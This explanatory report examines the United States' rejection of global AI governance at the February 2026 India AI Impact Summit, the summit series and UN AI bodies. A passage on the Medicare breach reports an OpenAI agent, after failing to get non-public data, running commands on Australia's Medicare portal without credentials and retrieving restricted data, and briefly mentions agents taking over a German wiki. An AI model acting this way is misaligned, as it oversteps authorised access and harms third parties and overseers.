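# The United States' opposition to global AI governance at the India AI Impact Summit, February 2026

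## What was the India AI Impact Summit?

The India AI Impact Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) that the Indian government hosted in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023, and the first held in the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. About a hundred countries sent delegations, and the heads of several leading AI companies attended.

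Two of the speakers disagreed about who should set rules for AI. António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, wanted governments to act together. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the American delegation, said that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI (White House, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). A day later, India released the summit's joint declaration, which the United States endorsed. Whether that endorsement contradicts Kratsios's statement depends a good deal on what "governance" means.

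### The basic terms

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, code or other content on request. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT is the most familiar example. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A model that counted as frontier two years ago no longer does.

Very few companies build frontier models, and most of them are American. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, who said that this work happens only "in the U.S. and a little bit in China". An American refusal therefore matters more than one from most other countries, because international rules that did not reach American companies would not cover most frontier development.

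On 10 February 2026, six days before the summit opened, India announced legally enforceable rules on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), including deadlines for removing them. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy DGA Group, ranks the rules among the strictest in the world.

AI governance includes regulation as well as the forums, technical standards, scientific assessments and company promises that shape how people build and use AI. Global AI governance is the part that operates above the level of individual states, and it ranges from discussion forums to treaty bodies with enforcement powers. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states that first met in Geneva in July 2026, is at the mild end of that range.

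"Guardrails" is the vaguest of the three terms. It can mean any limit on how people build or use AI, legal or voluntary, national or international. A company's promise to withhold a model it judges too dangerous is a guardrail, and so is a law against deepfakes. A politician who accepts guardrails has therefore said little about which limits they support unless they give details.

A binding instrument creates legal duties for the states that join it. For example, a state that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons takes on a legal duty not to acquire them. A non-binding instrument, such as the summit's declaration, states intentions that no one can enforce. The declaration's official text, which India's embassy in Serbia posted as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), repeatedly describes the projects it mentions as "voluntary", and several of them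 as "voluntary and non-binding".

### From safety to action to impact

Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a reference page on the summit series, lists the names and dates of the first three meetings. The summits differ in what they issued and how many governments signed.

| Summit | Dates | Main document | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU |
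| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60, without the United States |
| India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and organisations at the close, with the United States |

The British government designed the first summit, held at Bletchley Park, around the dangers of AI. *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (Jett and Perlo, 2026) describes a small group of government and business leaders who mainly discussed existential risk from frontier AI, meaning risk to the survival of humanity. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counts 28 signatories to the summit's declaration, leaving out the European Union.

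The Seoul summit kept to the same subject. (Abraham's figure of 27 countries is for a companion statement by ministers; fewer countries signed the leaders' declaration.) Its most concrete result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, says signatories had to assess risks throughout a model's life, define in advance which risks would be intolerable, and promise not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that line. The commitments were a guardrail in the full sense, though a voluntary one, and the results have been patchy. IAPS notes that several signatories have still not published the safety frameworks they pledged to write.

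The break came in Paris, at what France named the AI Action Summit. Vice President J.D. Vance, representing the United States, attacked the premise of the first two summits. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes his warning that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative sector", and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) recalls his dismissive reference to "hand-wringing about safety". The United States then declined to sign the summit's statement. Kratsios later described the speech as an effort to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", which fairly summarizes what the administration wanted from the series.

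Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, gave the figure of about 60 signatories for Paris in a session that Digital Watch, a digital policy site, transcribed as *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The figure is approximate, and Vaishnaw, whose government hosted the New Delhi summit, was comparing it with the larger number of signatories there. Abraham lists more than 100 countries as taking part in Paris, so the United States was one of many that attended but did not sign. The missing US signature still mattered most, for the reason Leicht gives.

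India then replaced "action" with "impact", by which it meant visible benefits from using AI in farming, health care, finance and public services. Company promises had also shifted a long way. In New Delhi, 13 developers signed what the government called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes one commitment to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI systems and another to test those systems better in under-represented languages and cultures. Neither resembles the Seoul promise to hold a model back.

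Some people close to the summit see this as a broader idea of safety rather than a retreat from it. Amlan Mohanty, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie India who advises the Indian government on AI policy, told Jett and Perlo that the New Delhi meeting took "a very expansive view of what safety means", including jobs and economic upheaval. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that delegates spoke with great urgency in the corridors about child safety, national security and loss of control over AI, but that none of this reached the official outcome. Both can be right about the discussions, but Brakel has the better case on the documents, because employment data does not restrain developers, even if it may help governments plan.

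The change of names partly reflects the hosts' priorities rather than a change of mind by the whole world. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the series still has informal governance, an ad hoc secretariat and agendas driven by each host. The British government held a safety summit because it was worried about catastrophe, while the Indian government wanted investment and wider access and held an impact summit. Brookings adds that much of the world now wants a share of AI and fears exclusion from it. Even Kratsios, who welcomed the new vocabulary, doubted that it was much more than "cosmetic". Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

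### The meeting in New Delhi

The summit combined a diplomatic meeting with a public exhibition of more than 850 exhibitors, both at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre. The Brookings piece, written by attendees, describes it as more of a trade show than a policy conference. The government had planned for five days. According to Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21; Here's Why* (2026), it added a sixth when registrations passed 300,000, and it closed the site to the public on 19 February for restricted sessions. This is why some reports describe a five-day summit and others a six-day one.

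Randhir Jaiswal of India's foreign ministry said on 20 February that 100 countries had come, 45 of them with delegations at ministerial level, along with 20 world leaders. The ministry that ran the summit later counted more than 100 countries and 20 international organisations. Emmanuel Macron of France and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil were among the leaders present. Neither the United States nor China, the two biggest AI powers, sent its head of state. Kratsios, the most senior American official there, ranked well below Vance, who had attended the year before. A vice minister led a small Chinese delegation during the week of the Lunar New Year.

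The companies sent top executives, including Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia cancelled at the last minute, and Bill Gates withdrew hours before a planned keynote. Those who spoke mostly praised India as a market and a source of engineers, but some also made forecasts about AI. Altman said the world might be only a couple of years from early forms of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Hassabis thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board, could arrive within five years. Perrigo reports that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis spoke to a hall more than half empty, because organisers had restricted entry at short notice.

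The size of the crowd depends on who counted, and what they were counting:

- Jett and Perlo give more than 250,000 registered attendees.
- Outlook Business puts registrations above 300,000, and Brookings also uses 300,000, as the number to whom India opened its doors.
- Vaishnaw claimed more than 500,000 visitors to the exhibition by the evening of 20 February, as News On AIR's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw terms AI Impact Summit a grand success* (2026) reports.
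- The ministry's final figure, in Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), is about 600,000 people in person.

The lower numbers are registrations, and the higher ones are the host's own count of visitors. The ministry does not explain how it reached 600,000, so it may have counted people once for each day they attended. The published figures support only a range of 250,000 to 600,000. Even 250,000 is far more than the number of invited guests at Bletchley Park.

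The government also counted investment pledges, which Vaishnaw put at more than $250 billion for infrastructure and about $20 billion in venture capital. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, together account for $210 billion of the total, spread over the next several years.

### 19 to 21 February

The United States rejected global governance in the last three days of the summit, before the declaration was published. The sources disagree only on the date of Kratsios's speech. AFP reported from New Delhi on Friday 20 February that he spoke that day. Perrigo, who was also in the city, and Jett and Perlo, whose news organisation interviewed Kratsios, give the same date. Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a summary from two days after the speech, gives 19 February. The White House text does not give the day. The date is 20 February, because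 three newsrooms reporting at the time outweigh one later summary.

When the United States agreed to the declaration is less clear. At a press briefing on the evening of 20 February, Vaishnaw said that more than 70 signatories had joined and that "all the major countries have already signed", but he would not release the list until the next day. If that was accurate, the United States had probably signed by that evening, and perhaps before Kratsios's speech that day. The public learned that it had signed only on 21 February.

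The list kept growing after the summit, from 88 countries and organisations on 21 February to 92 in ANI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with landmark global declarations* (2026), a news agency report from 2 March. The text gives 19 February as the date participants gathered, two days before anyone outside the negotiations could read the final version.

- Thursday 19 February: Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated the summit. Guterres spoke at the opening ceremony and said that a handful of countries could not decide the future of AI, according to United Nations in India's *UN chief concludes four-day India visit after AI Impact Summit address* (2026).
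- Friday 20 February, 10:30 to 11:25: Guterres opened a side event on the role of science in AI governance, which UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *India AI Impact Summit 2026* lists in its programme. There Guterres warned that AI is outpacing the world's ability to understand and regulate it.
- Friday 20 February, probably after Guterres: Kratsios told the summit that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI.
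- Friday 20 February, from 17:00: Vaishnaw briefed the press and held back the names of the signatories.
- Saturday 21 February: the summit closed, and late in the day India released the New Delhi Declaration, with both the United States and China among its endorsers.

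## What did the United States reject, and do its reasons hold?

Kratsios objected to making rules for AI above the national level, not to regulation in general, and his speech contains more support for regulation than the word "totally" suggests. His reasons are much stronger against a world regulator with power over AI companies, which does not exist, than against the forums, panels and voluntary codes that do.

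### The wording of the speech

Kratsios's central statement was "We totally reject global governance of AI." He then warned against "bureaucracies and centralized control", and later said that America preferred to work with other countries' technologies, data and languages "rather than imposing global standards". The only forum he criticised by name was the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He complained of its "general atmosphere of fear" rather than its powers, because it has none over companies or states. Even the atmosphere was hard to judge in February 2026, because the forum's first full meeting, in Geneva, was still more than four months away, although Axios (2025) treated a session in New York the previous September as the first Dialogue.

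He endorsed a good deal of AI governance, but said it "must be local" because it has to serve particular people with particular needs. He wanted rules to address specific uses and sectors and to build on existing law. A company that sells an AI tool to hospitals, for example, would then mostly face an updated version of the medical rules it already knows. He also called policy frameworks that safeguard the public interest "necessary" for people to trust AI. For the United States, he had in mind a national framework on children, censorship, intellectual property and workers.

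Kratsios favoured some limits set by a national legislature but opposed limits set by an international body. The word "guardrails" does not appear in his speech.

He evidently used "local" to mean national. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) point out in *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on ‘Domination’* that the White House has moved to override the AI laws of American states. The administration can reply that a single market needs a single set of rules. That is a fair reply, but it implies that local rules cause problems when a product crosses a boundary, and AI products cross national boundaries as easily as state ones.

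### An older position in broader words

Kratsios told the summit that the administration had said this "many times". It made an early full statement of the position in July 2025 in America's AI Action Plan, its strategy for winning what it calls a race for global dominance. *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints long extracts from the plan, with comments by staff of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

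In the plan, the administration complained that too many efforts by international bodies promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or gave Chinese companies a way to shape standards for facial recognition. The bodies it named included the UN, the G7, the G20 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. The administration also supported "likeminded nations working together" on AI. Michael Depp, one of the CNAS commentators, saw little new policy in this. Depp wrote that American governments had long doubted that the UN should make enforceable rules for AI and had proposed some vague codes of conduct of their own, including one on military AI.

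On 24 September 2025 Kratsios took the position to the UN Security Council. He rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, an NBC News report, quotes him. (United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting, has "in" where NBC has "and". The US government used "and" when it repeated the policy to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, so NBC's version is probably right.)

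The New Delhi sentence goes further than the New York one, in which Kratsios objected to international bodies that assert control. Without that condition, "global governance" also covers discussion forums, scientific panels and voluntary codes. The older wording fits American conduct better. The United States endorsed the summit's declaration a day after the speech, and Brookings notes that an American government centre still convenes an international network of AI safety institutes. Kratsios had also told the Security Council that a good future with AI depended partly on the "prudence and cooperation of statesmen", so he did not mean by "totally" that governments should stop working together.

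President Trump maintained this position at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, when he rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he promised to have the Department of Justice monitor the technology instead.

### Must governance be local?

Kratsios is right about many uses of AI. Countries disagree about which tools belong in a classroom, when a bank may let a model refuse a loan and what counts as defamation. They also have different courts and regulators to enforce their decisions. If a world body set the same rules on these questions for every country, the rules would probably be bad.

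Domestic law cannot eliminate harms that start in one country and spread to another. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, a response to the 2025 statement, gives three examples: a pandemic from a bioweapon that someone abroad designed with AI, a self-replicating cyberthreat, and a war between the United States and China over who reaches superintelligence first. India, which later hosted the summit, made a milder version of the point at the Security Council, where its diplomat Sibi George said that AI governance should take account of "interdependence across borders" (George 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*).

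Nonzero's examples are hypothetical, so Kratsios could count them among the "speculative risks" he complained about. But a real case occurred four months after the speech.

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without an account or password,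 and retrieved both public and non-public data.

The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the Australians that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). What angered the government was the delay:

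- 19 June: the agent entered the portal, at around four or five in the morning.
- 12 August, 54 days later: by this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs.
- 10 September, day 83: OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency behind Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: the agency's staff noticed the email during a daily sweep, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
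- 15 September: they confirmed that the weakness in the server was real.
- About 19 September, day 92: the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.

Albanese described the incident in a speech at the UN and complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

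Part of Kratsios's argument holds in this case. Australia was responsible for fixing the weak server, and the last nine days of delay happened inside its government. The government now plans a dedicated AI safety law for 2027. OpenAI sells its products to Australians, so the law could make prompt reporting a condition of doing business there. A defender of local governance would say that a country should respond to harm this way, by writing its own rule and enforcing it on companies that want its customers.

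But the first 83 days passed inside an American company. The agent was not a product on the Australian market, so an ordinary product rule would not have covered it. OpenAI decided to run the agent without the usual safeguards and with a route to other people's servers, and it decided when to review the logs and whom to tell. The American government was best placed to regulate those decisions. Many countries have neither Australia's rich market to bargain with nor a leader who can get Altman on the phone.

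Nolan (2026), writing in *Fortune* that September, describes another such incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters had reported it.

The remedy for these cases is narrow. Either the developer or its government must have a duty to warn a foreign government promptly. An international agreement could create that duty without requiring AI models to be licensed, and American law could create much of it too. The Medicare breach therefore does little to support a world regulator, but it is good evidence that governance need not be local just because countries have different needs, since Australia needed information that only people in another country had.

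### Who gains from a focus on risk?

Kratsios said that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects incumbents, the companies that already lead the market. Vance had said much the same in Paris. As in other industries, a risk assessment or compliance team costs a small company about as much as a large one, but the large one can spread the cost over far more revenue. Incumbents may even lobby for rules that their challengers cannot afford to follow.

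There is decent evidence for this from privacy law. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. Within a week, websites had cut their use of such suppliers by 15% for EU users. They dropped small suppliers more readily than large ones, so concentration in that market rose by 17%, and suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted among advertising suppliers. The study therefore supports Kratsios on the direction of the effect but doesn't settle its size or duration.

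The study also examined a law that covered nearly every business with a website. Frontier AI is different, because the main barrier to entry is the price of computing power. The administration conceded in the Action Plan that anyone who wants large-scale computing must often sign long contracts with the biggest cloud companies, which most academics and many start-ups cannot afford. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS warned that a few large companies could become "gatekeepers" as a result. Kratsios boasted in New Delhi that the four largest American AI companies would spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. A safety report costs a tiny fraction of that sum. Legislators can also exempt small companies by applying a rule only above a certain level of revenue or computing power.

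A bigger problem for Kratsios is that the argument has little to do with global governance, since a burdensome national rule favours incumbents just as a burdensome international one does. If fixed costs are the problem, a hundred different national regimes should be worse for a start-up than one shared standard, because it would have to comply with each of them. Kratsios listed "regulatory certainty and clarity" among the things American companies lack. His point about incumbents is a reason to keep rules light and exempt small firms, but not a reason to prefer national rules to international ones.

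The administration seems to apply the word "speculative" inconsistently. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the administration's stance partly to its doubts about existential risk, which Kratsios had described to the Security Council as an ideological fixation. Yet in its July 2025 Action Plan, the administration wrote that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it ordered evaluations to look for them. It did so even though no one had yet been harmed by an AI-designed bioweapon. The administration seems to sort risks by whether it regards them as matters of national security or associates them with its political opponents, rather than by the strength of the evidence.

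### Does it shut developing countries out?

In the same sentence Kratsios said that a focus on risk "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". He did not explain how, but restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could plausibly have that effect. Such models are among the cheapest ways for a poor country to use AI and keep its data at home. If rich countries restricted them for fear of misuse, poor countries would lose a lot for little benefit.

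In his speech, Kratsios gave the example of the "diffusion framework", a set of export rules from the last days of the Biden administration that he said put India in a "supposed second tier" for access to American AI. Janet Egan of CNAS confirms that the rules caused a backlash among allies and partners. But the United States wrote them alone, for the sake of its own lead in AI, so his clearest example of a restriction that held back a developing country is one of national rather than global governance.

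Later in the speech he named a lack of finance and a lack of technical expertise as two barriers that developing countries face and rich ones do not. He did not list safety rules. Ahmed Attaf, Algeria's foreign minister, had given the Security Council a similar diagnosis. By his figures, which United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* also records, internet coverage in Africa is 38%, against a world average above 68%. The continent has 18% of the world's people and 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Attaf also saw too little regulation as part of the problem, saying that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the information technology regulations they needed.

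Several governments on whose behalf Kratsios argued had asked for the opposite of what he offered. At that meeting, the ministers of Panama and Sierra Leone called for an international framework, and the president of Somalia called for global standards and protection against "digital colonialism". Kratsios presented no evidence that these governments had misjudged their interests, though foreign ministers can be wrong about what their economies need, and a small country gives up nothing by calling for global rules. His argument is a sound warning about badly designed restrictions, but its account of what keeps developing countries out of AI conflicts with the rest of his speech.

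### Centralization and tyranny

Kratsios warned that policies "in the name of safety" raise the danger of "tyrannical control". The serious worry is that a body enforcing limits on AI worldwide would have to know who owns large numbers of advanced chips and what they run on them, and could use that knowledge for surveillance. Authoritarian governments would have seats on the body, and perhaps enough votes to steer it. The administration's complaint about Chinese companies and facial recognition standards points to a small but real example. Russia has the same fear about Western states, and its delegate told the Security Council that they were over-represented there.

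Others at the Council meeting also feared concentrated power but drew the opposite conclusion. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said that very capable AI could tip the balance towards "a few companies, countries, or individuals". Timothy Kabba, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, wanted global governance to limit the power a few countries and companies hold over everyone else. If frontier AI stays under the control of a handful of firms, leaving it alone also centralizes power, in places where foreigners have no vote.

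No strong international body for AI has ever existed, so we can't tell from history which danger is greater. A reasonable person could decide that an enforcement agency with access to the world's data centres would be too dangerous whatever it prevented. But the argument depends entirely on the institution's powers, and existing institutions have almost no power. *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, answered the American criticism in September 2025 by saying that regulation stays with sovereign jurisdictions. Fear of tyranny cannot explain why the United States also voted against the UN Scientific Panel, whose 40 experts can only write assessments.

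Staying away also works against the administration's own goals. China's vice foreign minister told the same Security Council meeting that the UN should play the central role in AI governance. If Washington worries about Chinese influence over standards, it needs people at the meetings where delegates write them. The Action Plan's section on the subject is about countering Chinese influence in international bodies, and GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes a plan to advocate vigorously there for approaches that America prefers. That strategy requires taking part in those bodies, so it fits badly with total rejection.

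### The nuclear analogy

In his most vivid argument, Kratsios said the world must not let AI go the way of nuclear power. He said nuclear power was for decades the foundation of a future of abundance, but was "abandoned and left unrealized" because of fear. He argued that international forums are now spreading the same fear about AI.

Fear certainly played a part, but construction costs played a larger one in the United States than Kratsios allowed. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues, 2020) examined five decades of American data and found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first, whereas costs would have fallen if the industry had been learning from experience. Indirect expenses, such as supervising labour, accounted for more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment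 building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that increase. A supporter of Kratsios could answer that frightened regulators caused many of the delays behind the indirect costs. This is probably true to some extent, but the study's findings make fear too simple an explanation on its own.

In CNAS's commentary, Egan draws a lesson from nuclear energy that conflicts with the one in the speech. She says that "a couple of major incidents undermined decades of progress", and she praises the Action Plan's section on preparing for AI failures because she thinks one large accident could destroy public trust in AI. If she is right, people who want AI to spread should want to prevent accidents. Kratsios came close to agreeing when he named trust as one of the two main limits on adoption in America.

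The comparison is weakest on international governance, which is the point at issue. Nuclear power has had an international agency since 1957, with inspectors who check that states do not divert material to weapons. France, South Korea and the United States all belonged to the agency while their nuclear industries developed. France built reactors that supply most of its electricity, South Korea gets around 30% of its electricity from nuclear power and sells reactors abroad, and the United States nearly stopped building. An international regime that covered all three cannot explain these differences. Policy, cost and public opinion inside each country are more likely explanations. If anything, inspections helped the trade in reactors, because they gave exporters some assurance that a customer was not building a bomb.

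### Symbolic, or a sacrifice?

In the last argument, Kratsios told other governments that they need not join international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Taken literally, this applies only to those two kinds of effort. Alongside "We totally reject global governance", however, it sounds like a claim that every international agreement is either pointless because it has no force or a loss of national freedom because it does.

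Aviation is a counterexample, and Guterres had mentioned it to the Security Council as a precedent for AI. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a UN agency adopts common safety standards for international flights. National authorities license the pilots and inspect the aircraft, and a state that cannot follow a standard can notify the agency that it will differ. The United States hosted the conference that produced this system and has belonged to it ever since. A closer match for the Medicare case is the treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. It obliges a state to warn others quickly when an accident may send radiation across a border, but gives no one authority over the state's reactors. The United States is also a party to this treaty. Both treaties limit their members' freedom of action. Governments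 accepted those limits because they got something in return, which is an ordinary use of self-determination.

Softer forms of AI governance already exist. Hickok and Rotenberg recall that the first Trump administration worked with allies to establish the OECD AI Principles, which more than 50 countries have since endorsed. They also say that a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has influenced national laws and government purchasing. Rotenberg helped to draft the OECD principles, so he is not a neutral source, and it is hard to prove that a non-binding text changed a national law. Brookings describes an example that is easier to check, an OECD reporting framework through which AI developers disclose how they manage risk. Participation is voluntary and takes no sovereignty from any country, but outsiders can read and criticise the disclosures,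 which makes them more than symbolic.

In his own speech, Kratsios also announced measures to help developing countries pay for American AI, including a new fund at the World Bank, an international institution with a large bureaucracy. Trump had gone further at the UN in September 2025, when he offered to lead work on an AI system to help verify compliance with the treaty against biological weapons. The administration evidently accepts international institutions, and even binding treaties, when they finance or use AI, but objects when they restrict it.

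American policy is also less protective of other countries' self-determination than the speech implied. In the Action Plan, the administration urged allies to adopt American export controls on sensitive technology, and proposed using tariffs and the reach of American law to make them comply if they sell what America will not. It also set out to spread American AI standards "throughout the world", and CSIS notes that the executive order on AI exports from the same month aims at worldwide adoption of American "governance models". This differs from "imposing global standards" mainly in who writes the standards and whether countries adopt them through a purchase or a treaty. A purchase is easier to refuse until a country has built its public services on one supplier.

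The best defence of the dilemma is that weak institutions grow. A forum produces a declaration, the declaration becomes a code, and officials then ask for a body to monitor the code. Kratsios made this argument when he returned to the Security Council in September 2026. Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, a report in Turkish, reports him saying that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance, and that he saw no grounds for pausing development or creating new international structures to limit it. Institutions do sometimes expand like this, but others stay weak for decades, and the United States, as a permanent member of the Security Council with most of the world's frontier developers, is better able than anyone to keep them weak. The Stimson Center, a think tank that followed the 2025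 debate, found that states disagreed about the Security Council's role in AI governance, which makes it even less likely that the Council's power over AI will grow suddenly.

Other officials have been more open to international coordination. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, went to New Delhi with Kratsios and shares his view of global governance. He said in June 2026 that the White House was "highly skeptical" of "supranational bodies in the business of governance". But Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) also reports him saying that coordination with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes was under discussion, and that the administration had not yet decided what to do. An agent that breaks into a foreign health portal would fall under cybersecurity.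 Later that month, at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, Helberg again rejected a global framework and urged governments to see AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The Australian government did not yet know that OpenAI's agent had entered the Medicare portal six days earlier.

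## What did Guterres warn of, and what can the UN do about it?

Guterres raised two problems in speeches in New Delhi. On 19 February he objected to how few people control AI, and on 20 February he said that AI is developing faster than anyone can understand or govern it. The UN now has two bodies that can help people understand AI, but it has almost no power over the companies and governments that control the technology.

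### Control and knowledge

In *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, Guterres (2026) said that neither a small group of governments nor "a few billionaires" should decide the future of AI. He called for guardrails that keep people in charge of AI and accountable for it, and for common safety measures, which he hoped governments would advance at the Global Dialogue. He also asked for money for a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries.

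Guterres described that sum as less than 1% of a single tech company's annual revenue, which is true of the largest companies, such as Amazon. The fund would equal about a day and a half of the infrastructure spending that Kratsios boasted of. It could pay for training and computing time, but it could not enable poor countries to build frontier models. Guterres promised only "basic capacity".

At the side event the next day, Guterres said that AI innovation was "outpacing our collective ability to fully understand it, let alone govern it", according to UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development*. His remedy was the UN Scientific Panel, whose shared analysis would help governments "move from philosophical debates to technical coordination". He warned that without a common baseline, regions would adopt incompatible policies and standards, raising costs and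 weakening safety. Kratsios, who wanted regulatory certainty for American companies, might have shared his concern about costs.

Better science would not solve the problem Guterres raised on 19 February. It could help Kenya's government understand what a new frontier model can do, but Kenya would still have no say in whether an American company releases the model.

### What the two UN bodies may do

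The UN General Assembly created both bodies on 26 August 2025 in a single resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Governments had agreed to the idea a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN text on digital technology. The resolution covers only civilian AI, so neither body has a mandate to work on the ban on autonomous weapons that Guterres has campaigned for.

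| | UN Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, at most two per nationality or employer | All member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society |
| Timetable | One term of three years, to 11 February 2029 | Up to two days a year: Geneva in July 2026, New York on 3–4 May 2027 |
| Output | An annual report and shorter thematic briefs | A summary by two co-chairs |
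| Limits | Reports must be "non-prescriptive" | Discussion only |

The Panel reviews existing research and presents its findings at the Dialogue, where governments and others discuss them. The co-chairs then summarize the discussion. In 2027 the co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". Those will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether to keep the two bodies. The consultations are the closest the process comes to a negotiation, but the resulting text would not be binding.

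The Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, published by UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe. The Assembly could not have given the Panel such powers, because the Assembly's own resolutions on subjects like this are only recommendations.

The UN can produce binding rules in two other ways. A treaty binds the states that join it, and the United States could stay out. A Security Council decision can bind every UN member, but the United States or China could veto it. The UN therefore cannot impose a rule on American AI companies against the American government's wishes.

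### The vote of 12 February 2026

No delegation asked for a vote on the resolution in August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the United States did call for a vote at the same meeting on the UN's cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against. The United States did not formally object to the Panel until six months later, when the Assembly met to appoint the 40 members.

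The United States then asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2. Paraguay also voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

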